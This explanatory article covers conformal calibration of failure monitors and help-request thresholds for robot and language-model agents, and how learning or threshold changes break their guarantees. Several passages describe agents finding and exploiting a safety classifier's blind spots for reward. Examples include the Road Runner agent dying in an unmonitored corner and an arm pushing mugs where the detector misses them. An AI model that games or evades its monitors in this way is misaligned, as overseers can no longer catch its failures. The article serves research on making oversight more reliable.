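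But a single number is not enough to judge whether such a monitor is safe enough for a particular trap. If one step in ten is a failure, a coefficient of 0.68 could mean that the monitor misses 30% of failures and raises false alarms on 3% of safe steps, or that it misses 5% and raises false alarms on 9%. Someone guarding a vial would much prefer the second monitor. By contrast, Feldman and colleagues' guarantee for their quadcopters limits misses, because they calibrated on flights that a person had stopped as unsafe.

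### Requiring a warning in time

A monitor can flag every failure and still be useless if each alarm comes only as the mug falls off the table. The *lead time* is the number of steps between a request and the last moment at which help could work. Designers can account for lead time when they calibrate the threshold. Suppose a person needs three seconds to reach the arm's controls, and the arm takes ten steps per second. For each recorded fall, the laboratory finds the last moment at which help could have worked, keeps only the steps that came at least 30 before it, and takes the highest score among them. Setting the threshold at a low rank of these scores then caps the share of falls in which the arm doesn't request help at least three seconds before that moment.

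Scores are usually lower further ahead of a fall, so a longer lead time lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. Some falls give no sign three seconds ahead, and their scores up to that point look like those of safe attempts. If such falls are more common than the cap allows, the guarantee still holds, but only because the threshold drops so low that the arm stops to ask for help in almost every attempt.

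Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, developed a guarantee of this kind for agents that are already trained. Their method adds a conformal layer on top of the agent's policy. The user chooses a lead time and a maximum rate of unpreempted failures, meaning failures that arrive without a warning that far ahead. Katz and colleagues proved that the actual rate stays below this maximum for any policy, as long as the calibration episodes and the new ones are exchangeable.

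The guarantee alone would allow an agent to warn all the time, so they also train the score to produce few false alarms. They first tested this in small problems where every state fits in a table and the lowest false-alarm rate that any method could achieve can be calculated. The trained score came close to that rate. The training method also worked in simulations of a walking humanoid robot and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. Those simulations are too complex to calculate the best possible rate, so it is unknown how many of the remaining false alarms are avoidable.

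Training a detector to predict failures further ahead also changes what it detects. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that learns to recognise when a run is within a chosen number of steps of failing. Increasing that number consistently produced earlier warnings but did not always raise the share of failures caught. Removing the limit produced the earliest warnings, but the monitor then predicted that a run would fail eventually instead of soon. Such a warning may be correct but give a supervisor little idea of when to step in.

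### When it is better to wait

Early requests also interrupt some agents that would have recovered on their own, which wastes time and can cause a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this with language-model agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. A small critic model estimated the chance that a run would fail. When the estimate passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and sent the agent a warning.

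Let p be the share of runs that would fail without interventions, r the share of those that interventions rescue, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that they ruin. Interventions change the success rate by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is a gain only if p > d/(r + d). If interventions ruin as many good runs as they rescue bad ones, proportionally, they help only when more than half of all runs would fail.

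The critic was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. Yet on question-answering tasks, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the form of the intervention. Two other agents' success rates fell by between zero and about seven percentage points. Calibrating the critic's probabilities did not prevent these losses. Interventions did help on simulated household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed without them. In a pilot of 50 household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The formula gives a break-even failure rate of 82%, so interventions were expected to help. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on any intervention. But when only one run in ten succeeds, a pilot of 50 provides very few cases for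 estimating d.

These interventions were automatic, whereas a person can often look at the scene and decide to leave the arm alone, which would make d much smaller. Even so, stopping an arm mid-movement can spill a full cup. If the trouble is reversible, the designer can give the agent time to resolve it. Before a final trap, waiting is safe only while a human can still help, so the lead time should cover the human's response plus some margin, but not much more.

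### Choosing a threshold by running complete episodes

Recordings of unassisted episodes are enough to predict whether the agent will ask for help at all, because the threshold doesn't affect an episode until the first request. They don't show what happens after a request, because once a person has moved the mug, the arm encounters states that are not in the recording, with different scores and different chances of success.

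Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore run complete episodes, with help, at every candidate threshold. Their robot asks an expert for the next action whenever a learned score of its own uncertainty exceeds the threshold. A lower threshold does not always lead to more requests, because an early correction can put the robot on a course where it needs no further help. The researchers therefore cannot just take the highest threshold that is safe enough, and have to test all the candidates to find which of the safe ones leads to the fewest requests.

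For each threshold, the calibration procedure runs the robot from the same set of starting positions and counts the failed tasks. It then calculates the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the chosen limit. If this probability is small enough, the threshold passes. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one with too high a failure rate will pass by luck, so the procedure divides the permitted probability of error by the number of candidates.

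Suppose the arm may fail at most 20% of its tasks and the laboratory wants 95% confidence. With one candidate threshold and 200 test episodes, the threshold passes if no more than 30 episodes fail. With ten candidates, each can have at most 25 failures in 200 episodes, and the laboratory must run 2,000 episodes in all. A failure limit of 1% would require at least 528 episodes for each of the ten thresholds, or 5,280 in all, and at that minimum a threshold would pass only if none of its episodes failed. Running that many episodes is feasible only in a simulator or with mugs that are cheap to replace.

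Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in simulation with three robot models and four groups of tasks, using a separately trained program as the expert. The success rate reached its target in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in the other it was 78.9% against a target of 80%. With help, the models' success rates were on average 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than without it. However, the targets ranged from 35% to 80%, far below the reliability needed for dangerous traps, and they count task failures of every kind, not only those caused by traps.

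One model asked for help at 49% of its decision points on average, and its success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time. When the researchers replaced the learned score with the entropy of the model's actions and calibrated the threshold the same way, the robot asked at 59% of decision points and succeeded in 70.2% of tasks. On the longest tasks, even with the learned score, the expert chose about two-thirds of the actions and the robot still failed more than half the time.

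### When caution leaves the agent stuck

Some systems block dangerous actions instead of using a separate request threshold. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied one such system, called a *shield*, for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and conformal prediction turns each estimate into a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe enough from every state in the set. If no action qualifies, the aircraft is stuck and the episode ends. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a real system could then halt or raise an alarm to a human operator, so getting stuck would trigger the help request.

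They varied the probability that the set contains the true state from 95% to 99% and 99.5%, using simulated images and calculating the outcomes over up to 30 steps. Higher settings made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But the sets were also larger, which left fewer actions that were safe from every state in the set, so the aircraft got stuck more often. A comparison aircraft had a shield that trusted the network's single best estimate and always left at least one action available, so it could never get stuck. The first aircraft was more likely than the comparison aircraft to complete the run at 95%, but less likely at the higher settings because it got stuck so often.

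The other setting is λ, the highest risk that an allowed action may carry, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Scarbro and colleagues proved that if an agent perceives perfectly and never gets stuck, its chance of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. This bound compounds over steps, as false alarms do. At their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, the bound for 30 steps is 96%, and reducing it to 5% would require a λ of about 0.0017. A lower λ blocks more actions, so the aircraft would get stuck more often. Whether a lower λ is an improvement therefore depends on how quickly an operator can respond.

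## Why a changing policy breaks the calibration guarantee

The conformal guarantee requires the agent's next trap to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. An agent that is still learning keeps changing where it goes and what it does, so its next trap may not resemble those in the calibration set. Even after the agent stops learning, a new threshold changes when a human steps in, which changes the situations the agent meets. A change in the visited states caused by the agent's own policy or threshold is called a *policy-induced shift*. It can push the miss rate far above the certified cap even if the laboratory's calculation was correct.

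### Learning changes which traps the arm meets

Suppose mugs fall off the table in two ways. In kind A they slide off the front edge, and the detector misses 2% of these falls. In kind B they tip over at the back, where the camera has a poor view, and the detector misses 50%. While the laboratory records its falls, 95% are of kind A, so the miss rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%.

The arm then learns to keep away from the front edge, and only 40% of its falls are of kind A. The miss rate becomes

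0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 50% = 30.8%.

Nobody has changed the detector or the threshold, and the detector is as good at spotting each kind of fall as it was before. A miss rate of 30.8% can still mean very different things for the laboratory. These are the average counts for 6,000 attempts:

| | Kind A falls | Kind B falls | Missed falls | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 285 | 15 | 13.2 | 4.4% |
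| After learning, with most of kind A gone | 10 | 15 | 7.7 | 30.8% |
| After learning, with kind B in place of kind A | 120 | 180 | 92.4 | 30.8% |

In the middle row, the 5% cap no longer holds, but the arm has fewer falls and fewer missed falls than before. In the bottom row, it has seven times as many missed falls. A laboratory that looks only at the miss rate cannot tell these cases apart. If learning had made both kinds of fall rarer in the same proportion, the miss rate would have stayed at 4.4%.

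The scores within one kind of fall can also change. An arm that has learned to work faster gives fewer steps of warning before it pushes a mug over the edge. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for self-driving cars. Recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with what pedestrians do when the car accelerates. The car's plan depends on how far pedestrians might stray from their predicted path, which itself depends on the plan. Every policy update therefore breaks exchangeability, so the researchers adjust the safety margin before each one.

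A shift can also make the detector worse at ranking failures above successes, which a new threshold cannot fix. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms under four vision-language-action models. They trained a failure monitor on one task, froze it, and then switched to another task and another version of the policy. The monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. As with the noisy gripper score, recalibrating on new failures could still cap misses, but only with many more false alarms. For one of the four models, the monitor ranked failures as well after the switch as before. Each switch changed the task as well as the policy, and each monitor was trained on only ten runs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the policy.

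### A general bound on the rise

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. In the example it is 0.55, because the share of kind A falls from 95% to 40%. Since a miss is an event too, its probability cannot rise by more than this distance:

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + total variation distance.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that if the laboratory calibrates a conformal threshold for a miss rate of at most ε and the traps then change, the miss rate is at most ε plus the distance between the old traps and the new ones.

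For the arm, the bound is 4.4% + 55% = 59.4%, nearly twice the actual miss rate of 30.8%. The actual rise is the change in the mix times the difference between the two miss rates, 0.55 × (50% − 2%), or 26.4 percentage points. The bound must also hold for a detector that catches every fall of kind A and none of kind B, so it uses a difference of 100 percentage points instead of the actual 48.

A bound based on the distance between the old and new raw data can be very loose. If somebody repaints the wall behind the table, every new camera image differs from every old one. The total variation distance between the images is then 1, and the bound allows a miss rate of 100%. But the detector may ignore the wall, in which case the trap scores and the miss rate stay the same. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proved a bound that depends only on the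 scores, which can never be further apart than the raw data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the shares of old and new scores below any single cut-off. This is often much smaller than the total variation distance, and it suits a help-request threshold because the miss rate is the share of trap scores below a cut-off.

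The laboratory cannot get a number from any of these bounds before the policy changes. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating the total variation distance as impractical without knowing the probability densities, and the laboratory cannot sample the new policy's traps until the arm has met them. Comparing all the arm's attempts before and after learning would be misleading. Only 165 of the 6,000 attempts, less than 3%, end differently between the top and bottom rows of the table. The distance between the two sets of attempts can therefore be under 0.03 while the distance between the two sets of traps is 0.55.

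### Each request changes what happens next

A new threshold can change the mix of traps even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the arm has to carry each mug past the edge of the table and then hang it on a rack. Without help, 800 of 1,000 mugs fall at the edge, and half of the 200 that reach the rack fall there. If the detector misses 2% of falls at the edge and 50% of falls at the rack, it misses 66 of the 900 falls, or 7.3%.

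The laboratory then lets the arm ask for help. Whenever it asks, a human steadies the mug and the arm carries on. Now 984 mugs reach the rack, where 492 would fall without further help. The detector misses 16 falls at the edge and 246 at the rack, which together make up 20.3% of all the traps the arm meets. The recordings made without help contained few falls at the rack because most attempts had ended before reaching it.

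If the human ended each attempt instead, the rescued mugs would never reach the rack, and the miss rate would stay at 7.3%. False alarms at the edge would push it below that by ending some attempts that would have reached the rack. The rate would fall because the arm spent less time at the rack, where the detector is weak, and not because the detector had improved. The arm would also get less practice there.

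Economists and social scientists use the term *performativity* when a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a model that predicts a patient's decline can prompt treatment that prevents it. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) represent this effect by writing the data distribution as D(λ), a function of the threshold λ in use. A laboratory that collects data under one threshold and then switches to another has measured the new threshold's losses on data from the old one.

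The same problem affects comparisons between monitors. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a robot monitor both passively and with a rule that ended the run after a warning. Ending a run changes its course, so the paper treats the two sets of accuracy figures as not comparable.

### Quiet misses leave no label

The laboratory usually learns about a trap when the arm asks for help or something visibly goes wrong. A mug wedged behind the rack may cause neither. The arm then keeps making useless movements until the next scheduled reset clears the table, and nobody records a trap. Suppose the arm meets 100 traps, asks in time in 70 of them, fails visibly in 10 and fails unnoticed in 20. The records then contain 80 traps with 10 misses, so the recorded miss rate is 12.5% when the true rate is 30%.

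*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines *selective labels* as outcomes known only for cases that an earlier decision selected. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, *verification bias*, which arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the first test then appears to miss fewer cases than it actually does.

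*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 are found to have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But if patients without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan misses 43%. According to the paper's full title, the statistical corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, and a laboratory with a good detector will have few known misses.

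For a conformal threshold, the effect can build up. Suppose the laboratory recalibrates using only traps that the arm asked about. Every one of them scored at or above the old threshold, so the new threshold, which is one of their scores, can only stay the same or rise. A higher threshold excludes more traps from the next round. The calculation still produces a cap of 5%, but it applies only to traps like those the arm would already have asked about.

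Requests also make the labels less reliable because, as Jadhav and colleagues note, stopping an episode hides its outcome. Once somebody has taken the mug away, nobody can be sure whether it would have fallen, so some false alarms may be recorded as traps.

### Training against the detector removes the traps it can see

Some agents learn from their own trap detector, as PAINT does through its penalty for predicted traps. This training doesn't teach the policy to avoid traps that the detector misses.

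Suppose the arm would meet 100 traps in some period, and its detector misses 4.4 of them on average. If training removes 90% of the traps that the detector catches and none of those it misses, about 14 traps remain and the miss rate rises to 32%. If training removes 99% of the detectable traps, the miss rate rises to 82%. The number of missed traps stays at 4.4 in both cases, so the arm is safer than it was, even though the miss rate is higher.

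The outcome is worse if a missed trap also brings a reward. Suppose the arm earns points for clearing mugs off the middle of the table, and the detector misses mugs that are about to roll off behind the rack. Pushing mugs behind the rack then earns points without a penalty, so reinforcement learning will favour it. The arm can find the detector's mistakes through trial and error, without any intention to deceive.

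### Human blocking in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of whether a classifier could take over from a human who was preventing a learning agent from causing catastrophes. They used three Atari games. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The agent could avoid each one by changing course just beforehand, so the human needed no skill at the game.

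For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate these decisions and let it do the blocking for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. They set the threshold without calculating a guarantee. They started it very low, which blocks many harmless actions, and raised it gradually until the agent could learn the game.

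In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well without any catastrophes, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the classifier reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier had failed. In this game, an agent can earn more points by dying at a particular moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of struggling with the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier's training images probably included nothing like this. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

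Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as randomly searching for inputs that fool the classifier. They then spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The early failure therefore came partly from bad labels, although the agent's search made them matter so much.

The Pong classifier, by contrast, still blocked every catastrophe for agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The catastrophe in Pong is so simple that the classifier had no weak spot for an agent to find.

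The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but those agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent's chance of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten, even after it had mastered the game. Tests with learning switched off suggested the agent was forgetting what it had learned about catastrophes once it stopped experiencing them. A learning arm could likewise return to the front edge months after it had stopped going there, so the laboratory can't drop one kind of fall from the calibration set just because it hasn't happened for a long time.

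Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labelling time by multiplying the time per label, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The time was short because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and there were about 100,000 observations per catastrophe. Starting with an agent that already behaved that well would have taken 110 days of continuous labelling. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the estimate was at least a year.

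As the policy improves, falls become rarer, so checking whether the old threshold still works takes more attempts. If the arm falls once in 20 attempts, recording 59 falls takes about 1,200 attempts. If it falls only once in 1,000, recording 59 takes about 59,000.

### Tests where exchangeability fails

Exchangeability can fail without any learning. In *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring*, Kotla (2026) used recordings of 19 drivers in one Grand Prix to test whether conformal prediction could warn racing drivers before their tyres lost grip. For each driver, Kotla fitted a model of the normal relation between engine speed and road speed to data from the first half of the race. In the second half, the model's errors were correlated over time for all 19 drivers, according to a statistical test, and this correlation violates exchangeability.

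False alarms were far too common. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the first-half errors should flag about 5% of samples, but it flagged 23.4% and caught one of the 14 recorded incidents. A more elaborate rule, based on how much the errors varied over a short window, flagged 15.3% and caught none of the incidents.

Correlation over time is probably not the main reason for the excess. If conditions were otherwise the same in both halves, correlated errors would cluster the flags without raising their average rate much. Kotla fitted and calibrated each model on the same half of the race, which makes the calibration errors too small and the threshold too low. Cars and track conditions also change during a race. In all 14 incidents, the driver ran wide, which can happen without any loss of grip, so the study provides little evidence of how many real slips the method would miss.

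Ward and colleagues give a similar warning about their cable-handling robots. They use a single score per episode, which accounts for correlation within an episode but not for worn hardware, drifting sensors or operators who change their habits. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment.

Katz and colleagues found a milder effect when they deliberately broke exchangeability for their early-warning method. The rate of failures without a timely warning still rose above its limit, but relatively gradually. Their method is for already trained policies, so this is encouraging evidence about changed conditions but not about an agent that is learning to get past the detector.

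### When the guarantee fails gradually and when it fails suddenly

In the two-kinds example, the rise in the miss rate was the change in the mix multiplied by the difference between the two kinds' miss rates, so the rise is small if either factor is small. If the share of kind A falls from 95% to 90%, the miss rate rises from 4.4% to 6.8%. If the detector misses both kinds equally often, the mix can change completely without affecting the miss rate. The Pong classifier was close to this case, since it missed nothing whichever agent was playing.

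A change in how an agent chooses its actions can also have only a mild effect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a failure detector for language-model agents after making the agents' choices more random. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with reference data from the old setting, then rose to 0.814 with fresh reference data.

Small policy updates are not always safe, however, because their effects compound over an episode. If an update changes the arm's action at one step in 1,000, up to 39% of 500-step episodes will contain a changed action, and each of those episodes may continue differently from there. Since traps are rare, changing a small share of episodes can replace most of the traps.

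Sudden failures are most likely when the detector has a blind spot and the agent earns reward by entering it. The miss rate can be very low until the agent finds the blind spot. After that, the agent learns to return repeatedly for the reward, as in Road Runner, where deaths rose after 16 million frames. A long record of low miss rates is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low while the agent is still exploring.

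Feedback between the threshold and the data can also produce a sharp limit. Mahrous and Di Pietro measure the strength of this feedback with a number L. If two prediction rules differ by some amount, the total variation distance between the data they produce is at most L times that amount. They ask for a guarantee at equilibrium, where the rule is already the best one for the data it produces and retraining would not change it.

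When L is below 1, such a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data it requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². It needs four times as much data at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee the chosen error rate in every such environment and still give informative predictions. This is a proven worst-case result, so a particular system with strong feedback may still behave well.

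In their bank example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. Density matters because moving the credit threshold affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. For the arm, the feedback would be strong if many attempts scored close to the threshold and human help greatly changed what the arm did next. It would be weak if most attempts were clearly safe or clearly dangerous, because a small change in the threshold would then affect very few of them.

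## Recalibrating before each policy update

The laboratory cannot record the new policy's traps before the arm runs it. But it has recordings made under the old policy, can calculate how the new policy's choices differ, and decides how large each policy change is. Several methods use this information to correct the threshold or limit the policy before the update takes effect.

### Weighting old recordings

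Suppose the arm's falls are about to change from 95% kind A (off the front edge) and 5% kind B (over the back) to 40% and 60%, as in the earlier example, and the laboratory knows this in advance. It can reuse its old recordings by giving each one an *importance weight*, which is the probability of such a case under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A fall of kind A gets a weight of 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, and a fall of kind B gets 0.60/0.05, or 12. The detector misses 2% of kind A and 50% of kind B, so the weighted miss rate in the old recordings is

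0.95 × 0.42 × 2% + 0.05 × 12 × 50% = 30.8%,

which is the rate the arm would have after the change.

Conformal prediction can use the same weights. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, credit Tibshirani and colleagues with introducing this technique in 2019. The laboratory adds up the weights of the recorded traps that score below the threshold, instead of counting those traps. It then adds the weight of the new trap, as if the agent will miss it, and chooses the highest threshold at which this sum is at most a share ε of the total weight. If every weight is 1, this gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

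Weighting requires much more data. If the new trap could have a weight of 12 and the n recorded weights average 1, the new trap makes up 12/(n + 12) of the total. That share drops to 5% only with 228 recorded falls, whereas 19 were enough without a shift. Small samples may also lack the falls that now matter most. There is a 21% chance that 30 old recordings include none of kind B, and weighting cannot correct for missing falls.

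The method assumes a *covariate shift*, meaning that the policy changes how often the agent meets each situation but not how likely that situation is to turn out badly. This assumption can easily fail when the agent can still avoid a trap. For example, two policies may be equally likely to reach a state where a mug is sliding towards the edge, but the mug falls only under the policy that doesn't catch it. The weights then have to account for the agent's later actions as well as its current state.

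*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extended weighting to guarantees that hold with a chosen confidence for the particular calibration set in use. It also covered error rates that count only one class, such as the miss rate, where weighting the traps alone would require knowing how common traps are under the new policy. Applied to a 5% cap on the miss rate, its solution gives every safe attempt a loss of 0.05, every caught trap 0 and every missed trap 1. The weighted average loss over all attempts is then at most 0.05 exactly when the miss rate is at most 5%.

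A test of the method used synthetic bank data, split into three groups by the customer's credit risk, with a 5% cap on false alarms about fraud. The threshold was calibrated on two groups and applied to the third. When the high-risk group was the one left out of calibration, ignoring the shift led to about twice the permitted rate of false alarms. Weighting kept the rate within the cap in nearly every case, and the remaining excess was about a quarter of a percentage point. Weighting also missed less fraud than an older method, which discards recordings at random until the rest resemble the new mix. With a largest weight of 12, the older method would keep only about 83 of every 1,000 recordings.

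Weighting worked less well on images. Almeida and colleagues calibrated a classifier on six picture styles together, then applied it to one style at a time. Weighting usually brought the error rate closer to its 10% cap, but the rate was within the cap for only two styles. They conclude that the covariate-shift assumption did not hold. They also estimated the weights from unlabelled examples of the new data, which a laboratory doesn't have before it runs a new policy.

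### Weights over a long episode

The weights can instead come from the policies. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.10 and the new one takes it with probability 0.11, the weight for that step is 0.11/0.10 = 1.1. The physics of the table is the same under both policies and cancels out of the ratio, so the weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights of its steps.

Such products grow quickly. If every action in an episode is 10% more likely under the new policy, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The laboratory would need about 262,000 recorded falls to certify a 5% cap if the next trap could have that weight.

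Few episodes consist entirely of actions that the new policy makes likelier, so this is the worst case. Suppose instead that each step's weight is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 1,000 recorded episodes are then equivalent to about 370 unweighted ones if each has 100 steps, but only about seven if each has 500. To keep the weight of every 500-step episode below 12, the laboratory can make no action more than about 0.5% likelier at any step.

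The old policy must also have some chance of doing whatever the new one does. If an agent always asks for help at a trap score of 0.1, its data can't show what happens when it continues without help at that score. To learn from the agent's data whether a higher threshold would be safe, the laboratory would have to let it skip some of those requests at random, with a known probability.

The agent has usually learned its new policy from the old recordings, so the new cases are also not independent of the calibration set. Fannjiang and colleagues named this problem *feedback covariate shift* in 2022 and adapted conformal prediction to one round of it, in which a model trained on measured molecules proposes new ones to test. Prinster and colleagues extended the theory to many rounds in 2024. Computing the exact weights for many rounds requires summing over every order in which the data could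 have arrived, which is impractical for all but tiny datasets.

### Conformal Policy Control

With weighting, the laboratory can certify one policy that it chose in advance. If it instead estimates the risk of several policies and picks one that looks safe, it tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose ten policies each miss 8% of traps, and the laboratory tests each on 100 falls. Each policy has an 18% chance of missing five or fewer. If the errors in the ten estimates are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one policy will appear to meet a 5% cap.

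Conformal Policy Control makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The designer supplies a safe policy whose risk is known to be within a limit α, recordings of its actions and their losses, and a new policy trained in any way. The method then builds a compromise in which each action's probability is proportional to

the smaller of (new policy's probability) and β × (safe policy's probability).

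A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the new one. Suppose the arm can carry a mug by three routes, with a 1% chance of a fall through the middle of the table, 10% along the edge and 40% behind the rack:

| β | Middle | Edge | Behind the rack | Attempts ending in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (safe policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 7.0% |
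| 20 (new policy) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 14.2% |

If the laboratory can accept falls in 5% of attempts, the ideal β is 1. The laboratory doesn't know the figures in the last column, so it estimates each one by weighting the safe policy's recordings. It also adds an imaginary case with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight. If the recordings matched the true averages, this precaution would reduce β to about 0.89 with 1,000 recorded attempts and to about 0.46 with 100.

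To act, the arm can draw a route from the new policy and accept it with a probability that depends on how common the route is under the safe policy. If it rejects the route, it draws again. With β at 1, it always accepts the middle, and accepts the edge 15% of the time and the rack 5% of the time. It accepts 30% of its draws overall, and the accepted routes have the proportions in the table. This procedure, *rejection sampling*, avoids adding up the probabilities of every possible action, and the designer can change the risk limit without retraining either policy.

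### Why ordinary risk control cannot choose the cap

Ordinary conformal risk control assumes that more caution never increases the loss, so it can start from the boldest setting and move towards caution until a setting passes. But β changes which action the arm takes, not how bad a given fall is, so the average loss may go up and down as β increases. Suppose the estimated risks for β values of 0.2, 1, 2, 5 and 20 were 2%, 4%, 7%, 4.5% and 14%. A search from the bold end would stop at 5, although the 4.5% estimate might be low by chance. Prinster and colleagues search from the safe end and stop before the first setting that fails, which gives a β of 1.

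This search direction reduces the risk of a lucky choice but does not remove it. The theorem limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × s,

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one recorded case replaces another. With α at 5%, B at 1 and s at 2%, the limit is 6.9%. Prinster and colleagues proved a similar result for a setting that changes the loss directly, but its extra term depends on how abruptly the loss changes, which the designer may not know. With β, only the policy has to change smoothly, and the form of the compromise ensures that it does. The theorem assumes exact weights, however, and the working version approximates them by treating all past policies as one mixture.

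Prinster and colleagues tested the non-monotone version of risk control on medical answers written by a language model. The program kept only the claims that passed a confidence threshold, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share if it removes more true claims than false ones. Over 25 random splits, the share stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

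They tested policy control itself in two other experiments. In one, a program chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, covering robot-arm movement, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. They marked some examples as off limits and capped the selection of these at 20%. The program stayed within the cap while its prediction error fell, and in some cases its final error was lower than that of a program with no cap.

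In the other, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Policy control kept this share within the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests. Such a loose limit makes sense when a bad proposal wastes one test, but it would be useless for a trap.

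### Contexts, actions and later states

None of these experiments involved an agent whose action determines the next situation it faces. In Conformal Policy Control, each *context*, such as a medical question, comes from a fixed distribution, and the agent chooses an action in response. The method assumes that the environment does not change, and Prinster and colleagues say recalibration may be necessary if the contexts shift. The mug's position at each step depends on what the arm did in the previous step, so the contexts shift whenever the policy changes.

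The method can still apply if the context is the starting position and the action is the entire episode, because starting positions can keep the same distribution under every policy. But the cap β then applies to the product of the ratios over all the steps, so in a 500-step episode the arm could depart only slightly from the safe policy at a typical step. Rejection sampling would also be a problem. A language model can write a whole sequence and then discard it, but an arm cannot undo an episode in which the vial has already fallen. The arm would have to generate the episode in an accurate simulator first, or choose among a few complete plans before moving, as in the example of the three routes.

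### Performative Risk Control

A laboratory may want to keep the policy fixed and change only the threshold. This can also change which traps the arm meets, as the example of the rack showed. The procedure that Li and colleagues developed for this problem starts with complete caution and relaxes it in steps. Let λ be the level of caution, with the arm asking for help whenever its trap score is at least 1 − λ. At λ = 1, it always asks. In each round, the laboratory collects n labelled cases under the current setting and moves to the lowest λ for which

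(average loss in these cases at the new λ) + (confidence width) + τ × (reduction in λ) ≤ α.

The confidence width allows for an unlucky sample, and the last term allows for the change in the cases themselves. Here τ is the assumed maximum rise in expected loss per unit of change in λ.

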